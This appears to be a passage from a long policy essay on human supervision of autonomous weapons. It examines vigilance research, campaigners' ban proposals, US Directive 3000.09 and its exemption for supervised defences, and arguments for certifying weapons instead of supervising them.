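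Evidence about attention matters most for this ban, because a government may offer a supervisor as proof that it controls a weapon. If a drone's targets, area and time are so loosely limited that only the supervisor can prevent a wrongful attack, the vigilance experiments are a strong reason to reject that proof. They may not justify banning the drone, however, because the lack of control comes from how the army uses it. An army can limit a drone capable of searching for twelve hours to twenty minutes. Human Rights Watch would handle such weapons through duties on their users, and Article 36 would prohibit only systems that cannot meet those duties at all. Evidence of poor attention therefore mostly supports stricter limits on use, and supports a ban only when no workable limits exist.

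Human Rights Watch also argues that it would be legally difficult, and possibly unjust, to hold someone liable for a weapon beyond human control. The evidence about attention strengthens this point. If a navy orders a supervisor to sit alone through a six-hour watch and she fails to notice a friendly helicopter, it seems unfair to blame her for a lapse that decades of research would have predicted. But the officer who arranged the watch could have known about that research. Moyes wants accountability to extend beyond the commander to the system that produces and maintains the weapon. A law that held those people accountable, along with the people who plan the watches, could close much of the accountability gap without a ban.

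Stop Killer Robots (2021) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether or not the weapons are lethal, and keeps it separate from the ban on uncontrollable weapons. Article 36 compares the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects with the one between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. The main argument for the ban is dignity. Human Rights Watch objects to machines that select people to attack by matching their weight, heat or sound to a stored pattern. An attentive supervisor would not answer this objection, because the machine would still have picked someone out as a pattern of data.

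An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank also kills the crew, so campaigners who make the dignity argument have to explain why it matters so much whether the weapon was targeting a tank or a person. One of Moyes's concerns in *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019) is how and why a person becomes the object of an attack. He could say that a tank is a military object whoever is inside it, while a person walking along a road might be anyone. This moral distinction is plausible, but no experiment on attention could confirm or refute it.

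Another ground for prohibition is biased target recognition. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 warn that weapons could make more mistakes about people of a particular race, age or gender. A supervisor may reduce the number of wrongful attacks without making them less discriminatory. Suppose a system mistakes 1% of civilians in one ethnic group for fighters, and 3% in another. A supervisor who stops 40% of the wrongful attacks in each group lowers the rates to 0.6% and 1.8%, so people in the second group are still three times as likely to be attacked by mistake. If the supervisor has the same bias as the system, that ratio increases.

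Attention matters more when someone surrenders. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) explains that the law protects soldiers who are wounded or have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. A soldier may drop his rifle and raise his hands seconds before a strike, and no commander can foresee this at launch. Restricting the weapon to short missions over areas without civilians does not protect him. A government that wanted to use such a weapon might therefore promise that a supervisor would watch for surrenders. She would have to spot a rare and brief signal, perhaps on a poor video feed, and stop the weapon at once. The experiments give good reason to distrust that promise, although the campaigners' main objection is about dignity.

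Campaigners put little emphasis on operators' attention. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, but did not mention whether operators can stay alert.

### Supervision as a pretext

The limits of attention could still support a wider ban because governments might use a weak safeguard to justify dangerous weapons. A supervisor with a stop button is cheap, and a minister can easily describe her to a parliament. Her failures are hard to detect, because from outside, a supervisor who has decided to allow an attack looks the same as one who isn't paying attention. Her presence could therefore win approval for a weapon that would otherwise be too dangerous, and that weapon can be worse than a more accurate one with no supervisor. On this argument, only a ban would stop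 governments from using supervision as an excuse, because if a treaty allowed autonomous weapons "under effective supervision", every government would say that its supervision was effective.

Article 36 does not make the argument in quite this form, but its papers contain much of the support for it. The British defence ministry's doctrine left room for a drone that fired without human approval, even though Britain's 2013 promise sounded strict. Outsiders could not check how Britain would interpret the promise, because its weapon reviews and rules of engagement were confidential. In 2014, Article 36 demanded control that was "meaningful not formulaic" and warned that control could gradually erode as claims about better sensors led governments to let weapons operate over wider areas for longer.

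The British case only partly supports the pretext argument, because the government also said that it did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human intervention. The case shows that a promise of human control can be nearly empty, but not that such a promise brought a dangerous weapon into service. The argument remains a prediction, but a fairly plausible one, since a government that badly wants a weapon will look for a way to justify it, and employing a human supervisor would add little more than a salary to the cost.

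### A ban on relying on the supervisor

Instead of banning all autonomous weapons, states could agree not to count human supervision when deciding whether an attack with one would be lawful. Reviewers and commanders would assume that no one will stop the weapon, and ask whether its targets, area and hours of operation are limited enough anyway. An autonomous gun on a ship would probably pass this test in open water, but a drone that hunted radars over a town for twelve hours would fail. Both could still have a supervisor as a backup.

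The rule fits well with Article 36's duties of 2024 and the ICRC's limits on use, most of which apply whether or not a person is supervising the weapon. Its main drawback is that good supervision counts no more than bad. A navy whose crews stopped 80% of wrongful attacks in realistic trials would get no credit and might have to give up a useful weapon. States could allow credit for trial results, but each government would then run its own trials, probably in secret, and supervision would again serve as an excuse, this time based on those results.

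A supporter of a ban could reply that secrecy weakens the narrower rule too. A government that may no longer cite its human supervisor as a safeguard can instead exaggerate the weapon's accuracy or claim the area is emptier than it is. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor, and that the stigma they attach to a weapon can influence even states that do not join the treaty.

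The point about stigma is good, and the narrower rule has no obvious equivalent. The point about monitoring is weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines. An inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine knows what it is, but an armed drone may, like the Kargu-2, be autonomous on one occasion and not on another, as Article 36 also points out. A total ban would therefore also be hard to monitor, and it would outlaw the ship's gun. Limits on area and time can at least be checked, for example against a flight log, whereas a supervisor's attention leaves almost no record.

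### Remote pilots also have to watch for hours

Armed drones with remote crews pose a different problem for the argument. According to British government figures in *Killer Robots*, the Reaper drone had carried out more than 40,000 hours of surveillance over Afghanistan by October 2012 and released 293 missiles and 52 bombs, or roughly one weapon for every 116 hours. The crews had other work to do, such as flying the aircraft, so they were not simply waiting to fire. But if long periods of attention made a weapon unacceptable, the Reaper would be an obvious candidate for a ban. Article 36 does not count a drone as an autonomous weapon while an operator controls its strikes, so its proposed prohibitions would not cover the Reaper.

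A supporter of prohibition can answer that a Reaper usually does not fire when its crew stops paying attention, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks anyway. This is a strong answer, but it doesn't cover every mistake. A tired crew may misjudge who is on the ground or, after launching a missile, fail to notice a child running towards the target. According to Article 36, the rules of engagement that barred Brimstone's autonomous mode in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each engagement until impact. That also takes close attention, but only for one engagement, which is far easier than staying alert for a whole patrol.

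The comparison therefore counts against weapons that attack by default when their supervisor lapses, and not against long watches as such.

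## US Directive 3000.09 and the standard of appropriate human judgment

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than meaningful human control. A weapon can meet this standard even if nobody watches it after launch, so evidence that people supervise badly is a weaker objection to the Directive than to a rule that relies on supervision. But the Directive does rely on supervision in one place, where it exempts some weapons from the department's most senior review partly because a person supervises them.

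### Which text is in force

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, signed the original Directive in November 2012. The department amended it in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group, but imposes no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called it "a clarification, not a major change".

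The requirement about human judgment is nearly word for word the same in the 2012 and 2023 versions. In 2012 the department defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 definition omits the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

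A third version is due. In June 2026, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. In July the online journal Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline fell in early September, but the department does not seem to have published a new text by early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one that outsiders can examine.

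### Judgment before launch

The directive's sentence about human judgment applies to designers, who must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Neither passage requires anyone to judge each target or watch the weapon while it runs.

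The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, explains that judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not mean manual control or a human in the loop. Someone has to assess the place where the weapon will operate and decide to deploy it, after which it can operate autonomously. US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have claimed it does.

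For a drone that searches open country for enemy radars, the directive may require only the judgment people use before the drone finds anything. Engineers decide which signals it will treat as a radar, and senior officials decide whether the Defense Department should have it at all. A planner picks the area and the hours. A commander considers whether civilians are likely to be there and authorises the mission, and an operator launches the drone.

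The engineers' judgment counts for less than it may seem to, though, because the Directive calls for the judgment of commanders and operators, who know the particular mission. An engineer who trained the drone's recognition software three years earlier doesn't know that mission. Good design can inform the commander's judgment but cannot replace it, so the Directive instructs reviewers to check a design against the way people will plan for and use the weapon.

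Militaries already have procedures for decisions of this kind. In *Autonomous Systems*, a volume Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, the Dutch marine Mark Roorda describes how people settle the legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage of NATO's targeting process, before anyone deploys a weapon. This answers the charge that an unsupervised weapon acts without human decisions. But the procedures don't help much when the facts change after launch, so a commander who relies on them has to know how quickly that might happen.

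### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

The US delegation explained its choice of the word "judgment" in a working paper for the CCW in August 2018. It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if she pressed a button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike. It also argued that taking control away from people can serve their intentions better, citing a system on US fighter aircraft that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

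In 2013, Article 36 had used a similar example of an operator pressing a button to argue for meaningful human control. Article 36 and the United States therefore agree that a person can physically control a weapon without deciding anything. They disagree about what the human decision has to cover. Article 36 calls for a decision on each individual attack, while the American phrase refers to judgment over "the use of force", which could allow one decision to cover many strikes.

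The aircraft example supports less than the delegation wanted. Almost every pilot wants to avoid the ground, and the ground is easy to identify, so the software can safely assume what the pilot intends. The crew of a ship's gun also has an obvious intention, to destroy missiles and spare helicopters, but it is difficult for the gun to distinguish between them. If it misidentifies a target, taking control away from the crew defeats their intention.

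### What the Directive requires of a supervised weapon

The directive's more specific duties are more concrete than the word "appropriate". They apply to both supervised and unsupervised weapons, including those that are exempt from senior review.

Developers must test the hardware and software thoroughly, and then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and test again after changes to make sure critical safety features still work. They may test the supervisor too. The Department of Defense counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes of failure, so a supervisor who overlooks a helicopter should concern developers as much as a broken sensor.

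But the Directive sets no limit on how long a supervisor's watch may last or how many weapons one person may supervise, and it does not specify what share of errors a supervisor must catch. It requires developers to "minimize" failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". If a test found that crews stopped 40% of wrongful attacks, the tester could not tell from the Directive whether the crews had passed.

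The weapon's interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. It must show the state of the system, distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. These requirements help an operator understand what is happening and act on it. If Puscas is right about the display on the *Vincennes*, a better one might have saved the airliner. The requirements do much less to help an operator notice that she needs to intervene. A light showing that the gun is in automatic mode doesn't help a supervisor who hasn't looked at it for an hour, and the Directive doesn't require an alarm that would make her look.

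The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. An operator who knows how a gun misclassifies slow aircraft has reason to doubt it when it makes that mistake, but that knowledge will probably not keep her alert through a long watch.

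Of the directive's requirements, the limits on time and area depend least on human attention. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. A drone that drifts outside its search area should therefore stop by itself, even if its supervisor hasn't noticed.

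The Directive is weaker than the ICRC's proposal in that its limits on time and area depend on what the commander intends. The ICRC wants outside rules to restrict how long and how widely a weapon may search, and to keep it away from civilians. Under the Directive, if a commander intends a twelve-hour search over a town, a drone that stops after twelve hours has met the duty on time and area, though the law of war may still forbid the mission.

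### Senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

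At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing. At the second, they must verify that the weapon's interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to allow people to exercise appropriate judgment. This gives them a natural occasion to examine the problem of attention, though the Directive does not require them to do so. If the department's case for a drone depended on a supervisor spotting civilians during a long patrol, the three officials, who have the power to refuse approval, could ask to see how crews had performed on a long patrol.

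In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA's database of AI laws.

### The exemption for supervised defences

An autonomous weapon does not need senior review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only materiel (equipment), and it defends a crewed installation or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves only seconds to respond, and a saturation attack sends more missiles or drones than a crew could handle one by one. A ship's defensive gun is a clear example of an exempt weapon. The 2012 Directive had a similar exemption for crewed installations and platforms, and in 2023 the Defense Department added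 supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.

The table applies the rules to several hypothetical weapons, each a new design that no earlier approval covers.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's gun that shoots at missiles, with a supervisor | No | Supervised defence of a crewed vessel |
| The same gun without a supervisor | Yes | No exemption applies |
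| Drone that searches for radars, with a supervisor | Yes | It attacks and does not defend |
| Gun that protects an uncrewed boat, with a supervisor on shore | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel |
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous |

Both guns need a supervisor to be exempt from the full review, though the drone shows that supervision alone is not enough. Removing the supervisor from the first gun triggers the review even if nothing else about the gun changes. The Directive thus makes the exemption depend on a supervisor in the situations where she can do least. Her base or ship may go for months without an attack, and people's attention fades on such watches. When an attack comes, she may have a few seconds to judge each target, or dozens of targets to judge at once.

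The Directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose a gun malfunctions and begins to shoot at friendly aircraft returning to a base, one every ten seconds. A supervisor who stops it 25 seconds after the first shot is too late to prevent three attacks. If a long, quiet watch has slowed her to 65 seconds, she is too late to prevent seven. An alert supervisor can therefore save four aircraft that a slower one would lose, but she cannot save the first. Whether the gun meets the definition depends on whether the department considers the loss of one aircraft, or three, acceptable.

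Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 Directive, devoted much of a 2016 report on operational risk to the time people take to regain control of a failing autonomous weapon. He argued that the harm such a weapon can do depends on this delay and on how dangerous the weapon is. Vigilance research suggests that the delay grows over a watch, so engineers who measure it with fresh crews will get a figure that is too low.

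The department has some good reasons for a lighter review. Navies know a lot about such guns from decades of use. Firing at a missile or a drone is much safer than firing at a truck, and people who live on a base could die if its defences are approved slowly. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing, legal review and interface requirements, and officials must document that a weapon qualifies before development and again before fielding.

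These reasons justify trust in familiar weapons that shoot at missiles in places with few civilians, but not in the supervisor. The exemption also covers weapons that the reasons do not fit. A new gun that recognises targets by machine learning can qualify as easily as one that follows rules from the 1980s. "Materiel" includes much equipment with people inside, such as aircraft and patrol boats. For uncrewed vehicles and vessels, the exemption does not mention fast or massed attacks. A gun that protects a drone boat from approaching speedboats could therefore escape senior review, even though the drone boat has no crew to protect and the speedboats may belong to fishermen.

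Weapons exempt from senior review still go through ordinary reviews, which the department is trying to speed up for defences against drones. Many of these defences would qualify for the exemption when a person supervises them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The order sets a ten-day target for legal reviews once reviewers have the information they need, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk.

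Relying on an earlier review is often sensible, since repeating it adds little, but it also means accepting that review's assumptions about the crew. A review team might approve a gun after an exercise in which operators took turns every half hour, and a remote base might then assign the night watch to one person. If nobody treats the longer watch as a material change, nobody will review it.

The department could keep the exemption but require evidence that supervision works. Officials already have to document that a weapon qualifies, and they could include results from tests in which operators stand full-length watches and try to catch planted errors. Or the department could drop the supervision condition and base the exemption on what weapons shoot at, where, and how well the department understands them. The ship's gun would still qualify, but a drone boat's gun would have to qualify without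 credit for a supervisor on shore who may not be watching.

### The case for a flexible standard

The United States defends the word "appropriate" on the grounds that any fixed rule about supervision would be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. Its 2018 working paper argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within a weapon. Before the 2023 revision came out, Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the Directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. He knows the policy well but is not a neutral judge of it, because he was then directing the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review.

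Horowitz and Scharre had made a related argument in a 2015 primer on meaningful human control, warning against defining control so strictly that it would hardly ever have existed in war. Their own definition requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, to know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and to be properly trained. It also requires engineers to design and test the weapon for effective control. All of these conditions could be met before launch, even if no one monitored the weapon afterward.

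A rule that someone must approve every shot would be too strict for the ship's gun, because the crew could die waiting for approval. A rule that someone must be able to stop the weapon at any moment would exclude a missile that loses its radio link on the way to a target, even if an officer chose that target with great care. The same rule would be too lax for the drone that hunts radars over a town for twelve hours, because the drone would comply as long as somebody sat at a screen with a stop button.

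The vigilance experiments strengthen this last point because they show that a supervisor's presence guarantees little. Someone who wants strict limits on autonomous weapons can accept this part of the American argument.

The argument for flexibility counts against a single rule for every weapon, but a standard can vary by weapon and still set minimums. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules also vary with the weapon, its targets and its surroundings, yet they set a default that a government must justify departing from. The United States could likewise let the required judgment vary and specify the least it will accept for each kind of weapon, such as a fresh look at the area within an hour of launch.

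The United States also argues that automation can help armies comply with IHL. Another of its 2018 working papers gave several examples: munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, better estimates of a weapon's likely effects, more accurate targeting, and machines that reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. The last example is somewhat persuasive. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that does not slow down, whereas a robot can wait because the army can accept losing it.

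Most of these benefits do not require a weapon that selects its own targets. A commander can use better maps of where civilians are and still choose each target herself, and a munition can deactivate itself even if a person aimed it. More accurate target selection is the benefit that would justify autonomy, but it is also the hardest to demonstrate, because the weapon must be compared with people who have the same information and good tools. Those people do make mistakes, including the deference to machines that Horowitz and Kahn measured. Some supporters of automation would certify a weapon's accuracy instead of supervising it, but the Directive requires both human judgment and testing.

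Critics and defenders of the Directive both cite the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Critics argue that the operators had become passive supervisors. Defenders attribute the shootdowns to failures of design, testing and training, all of which the Directive regulates.

### How much "appropriate" rules out

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, noted that the department had again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. Without a definition, an official can call almost any level of judgment appropriate after the fact.

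The standard of appropriate human judgment rules out a weapon that switches itself on and chooses its own war zone, because such a weapon would leave no room for a commander's judgment about where and when to use force. But no armed force is asking for one. The standard doesn't resolve disputed cases, such as the twelve-hour drone. If the commander has read a report on the town and approved the mission, one official could find her judgment appropriate and another could find it far too thin, with nothing in the text to determine which of them was wrong.

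Critics of the Directive also use imprecise terms. Article 36 asks users to "sufficiently" understand a weapon, and the ICRC would ban weapons that nobody can predict with "reasonable" certainty. A rule covering many kinds of weapon probably needs some word like these. But under the Directive, the department writes the standard, applies it and decides whether it has complied, whereas if a treaty used the word "sufficiently", other governments could publicly dispute a state's reading of it over many years.

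All the senior reviewers work for the department. Their advisory working group consists of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces, although it includes representatives of the general counsel and the director of operational testing. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the reviewers refuse approval, or whether they have ever asked about a supervisor's attention.

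The department also decides which weapons count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if the department does not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Regional commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption, so an officer cannot lawfully switch modes on their own authority. Still, the safeguard is an instruction, which may be harder to follow when the enemy jams the link and the drone could find its target without that link.

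The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the Directive covers only the Department of Defense. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies.

Outside evidence on how closely the department follows its own guidance is limited. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

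Ten projects are a small sample out of more than 300. Some were at an early stage, some were not weapons, and the principles come from a memo that does not have the force of the Directive. But the Directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI, and it relies on monitoring to detect when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests. If project officials don't know whether that monitoring will happen, the duty to retest may go mostly unfulfilled.

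The Defense Department has a strong motive to police itself when its weapons endanger its own people. A ship's gun that shoots down American helicopters is a disaster for the service that bought it, which would want to prevent this even without a treaty. The motive is weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians, whose deaths the department may never learn of. Letting the department judge its own compliance is therefore easier to accept for a ship's gun than for a drone over a town.

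### The pending rewrite

The order to update the Directive came as the Pentagon was trying to field autonomous weapons much faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single command, due to reach initial capability by October 2027. More new weapons would mean more senior reviews, unless the department narrows the review or widens the exemptions.

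In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, would put requirements for review and verification into law. A future secretary could not remove them by reissuing a policy document, although the word "appropriate" would be just as vague in a statute.

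Compressed testing would probably most reduce what the department learns about supervisors. Engineers can run software through a million simulated attacks overnight, but a trial of a six-hour watch takes six hours, and measuring how often supervisors miss a rare event takes many crews. A programme that is behind schedule has an obvious reason to cut those trials, and the 2023 text does not specifically require them.

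## Certifying the weapon instead of supervising it

An army could test the weapon itself instead of testing how well crews supervise it. Trials of supervision are slow and may show that crews do it badly. If tests showed that the weapon picks out targets better than people do, people might not need to supervise it in use. Supporters of this approach accept that human supervision is unreliable but deny that control requires it.

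Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy F/A-18 pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Technology and Society*, 2019) that "meaningful human certification" should replace meaningful human control. Sharkey used Cummings's Tomahawk experiment to argue that people must have time to deliberate, but Cummings concluded that armies should, where they can, stop relying on people in the last moments before an attack.

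### A helicopter and an embassy

Cummings starts from two American mistakes. In 1994, US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Hind helicopters. One controller on a radar aircraft had let the Black Hawks into the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

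In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The coordinates came partly from faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the error.

The helicopters were moving, and nobody had identified them in advance. Cummings thinks people are bad at judging such targets. Time pressure makes them overlook relevant information, and even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. But in 2019 she thought machines were worse, so she wanted people to keep choosing moving targets for the time being.

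Cummings sees much less for a person to do when the target is a building. Analysts choose it days or weeks ahead, a senior official consults lawyers and approves it, and the pilot mostly carries the bomb to the release point. He can call off the attack if he sees civilians, but he is also flying the plane and watching for anti-aircraft missiles. A Tomahawk can do the same job from more than 1,000 miles away, with an accuracy of metres. Cummings is equally doubtful that an operator can reliably divert a weapon that sends back pictures until impact, because the operator has too much to take in and too little time.

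Her argument rests on hurry, workload and bias. She does not use the vigilance experiments, though they would strengthen her case against relying on supervisors during long patrols.

### Two layers of certification

In the first layer of Cummings's scheme, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is lawful and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the second, engineers must show that the weapon can find and attack such a target more reliably than a human can.

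Cummings thinks the Tomahawk already qualifies for certification against fixed, well-mapped targets. For a weapon that seeks moving or newly discovered targets, manufacturers and the armed services would have to prove that it is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying them, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement. If a weapon ever performed that well, she thinks armies would have an obligation to use it. The proof would have to meet international standards that nobody has written yet, and manufacturers and the armed services would also have to show that the weapon resists hacking.

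Under this scheme, people lose only the job of stepping in at the end. They still choose the targets, set the conditions, design the tests and answer for the results.

The Tomahawk is a poor example for this debate, though, because a person picks the building it hits. Cummings defines autonomy by how a machine handles uncertainty, regardless of who selected the target, so she can call the Tomahawk partly autonomous and warn that a ban would prohibit weapons already in use. The prohibitions that Article 36 and Human Rights Watch propose would not cover a missile aimed at a building a person has chosen.

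The embassy bombing is also awkward for her argument, since even a perfectly certified missile would have gone where the planners sent it and hit the embassy. She accepts that people make mistakes in the first layer, but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

Her account of the technology is now seven years old. She showed a neural network misidentifying a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in positions that are rare on roads but common on battlefields, such as lying on one side. Image recognition has improved since then, and a current system might recognise all three. Her more basic complaint was that engineers could not predict which images a network would get wrong. This makes certification hard, and she admitted that nobody had solved the problem for weapons, driverless cars or surgical robots.

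### When an override does harm

Cummings would keep people in charge wherever they perform better than the machine. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that some future weapons might comply best with the law if nobody could override them.

IHL requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Hua, a lawyer, finds it far from clear that this duty demands any minimum of human control over a weapon that learns. Supervision should be judged by whether it reduces harm to civilians, and it might increase that harm. The weapon could process far more intelligence than its supervisor can, and its reasoning may be too opaque for the supervisor to see a mistake coming. With a gun that follows simple rules, the supervisor may notice an irregularity before it fires, but a neural network may give no such warning.

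In Hua's main example, a weapon plans a strike on target X that would kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrules it and chooses target Y, which looks more lawful to her because it resembles cases she knows. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require designers to insulate the weapon from her intervention. This argument makes sense only if the strike on Y kills more than ten civilians, but in the example as printed it kills fewer, so the override saved lives.

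Even with that correction, the example assumes that the weapon's forecast is right. A supervisor who sees a weapon choose the target that seems likely to cause more casualties cannot tell whether it has forecast the outcome better than she has or malfunctioned. Removing the override prevents her from spoiling a good decision, but also from stopping a bad one. If testers watched crews make 100 overrides and found that 70 stopped an error while 30 replaced a better choice with a worse one, the weapon should probably keep its override. If the numbers were reversed, Hua would have a reasonable argument for removing it.

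Hua proposes tests of roughly this kind. She starts from a standard proposed by another lawyer, Alan Schuller, who requires no further human involvement before a weapon attacks if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. Hua adds that designers should make compliance as likely as they feasibly can. They should also test the weapon with different operators in each battlefield scenario, because some operators will trust it too much and others will overrule decisions that are odd but right.

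Hua's optimism comes partly from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players. But Go has complete rules, which always determine who won. A weapon that learned to minimise civilian harm would need an equally reliable count of the civilians it had harmed, which armies often lack even after an attack. Hua expects the extra programming to cost almost nothing. That may be true of writing the goal into the software, but measuring whether the weapon achieves it would be expensive.

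### How bad are people?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defends certification by criticizing the alternative. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his emotions in check.

Heller collects a great deal of evidence about real soldiers. In one experiment, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In an American army study of 2,000 soldiers, a quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets in simulated combat. Patriot operators made more mistakes about an aircraft when misleading information reached them early in its flight, because they clung to their first impression. He also cites the 2021 American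 drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators expected a suicide attack from a particular kind of car and ignored signs that they were watching the wrong one.

Heller thinks supervisors have most of these weaknesses and a few more. They may trust the machine too much or too little. They can watch constantly, which wears them out, or wait until the weapon selects a target and then have to switch at once from very little mental effort to a great deal. Faster weapons and swarms would make both options worse. The people who program and activate a weapon make their decisions earlier, usually when they are rested and have time to consult others. He therefore adopts Cummings's proposal.

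Much of this evidence is not relevant to supervision. Bad marksmanship is a reason to give soldiers guided weapons, but a person can still choose the target. A supervisor in a quiet room is not under fire and can be well rested. Heller is also more pessimistic about training than some of the evidence warrants. He reports that expertise does not keep people from trusting a machine too much, but the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, possibly because of their training.

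The planners of the embassy bombing also had time to think, and they still chose the wrong building. Calm decisions are probably better on average, but a mistake in a weapon's software can spread much further than a soldier's. A frightened soldier may mistake one farmer's spade for a rifle, but if an engineer builds the same error into a thousand drones, all of them will have it until someone discovers it.

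Evidence that people judge badly also does not show that a machine judges well. Heller says it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers, and he regards recognising surrender as little more than recognising objects. A certifier would have to test both forecasts. Schwarz and Renic reply to his article in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), and he answers his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

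### What a certificate would have to show

Suppose a certifier wants to be 95% confident that a drone attacks wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

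So a clean record in n trials puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. A weapon that fails once or twice needs more:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
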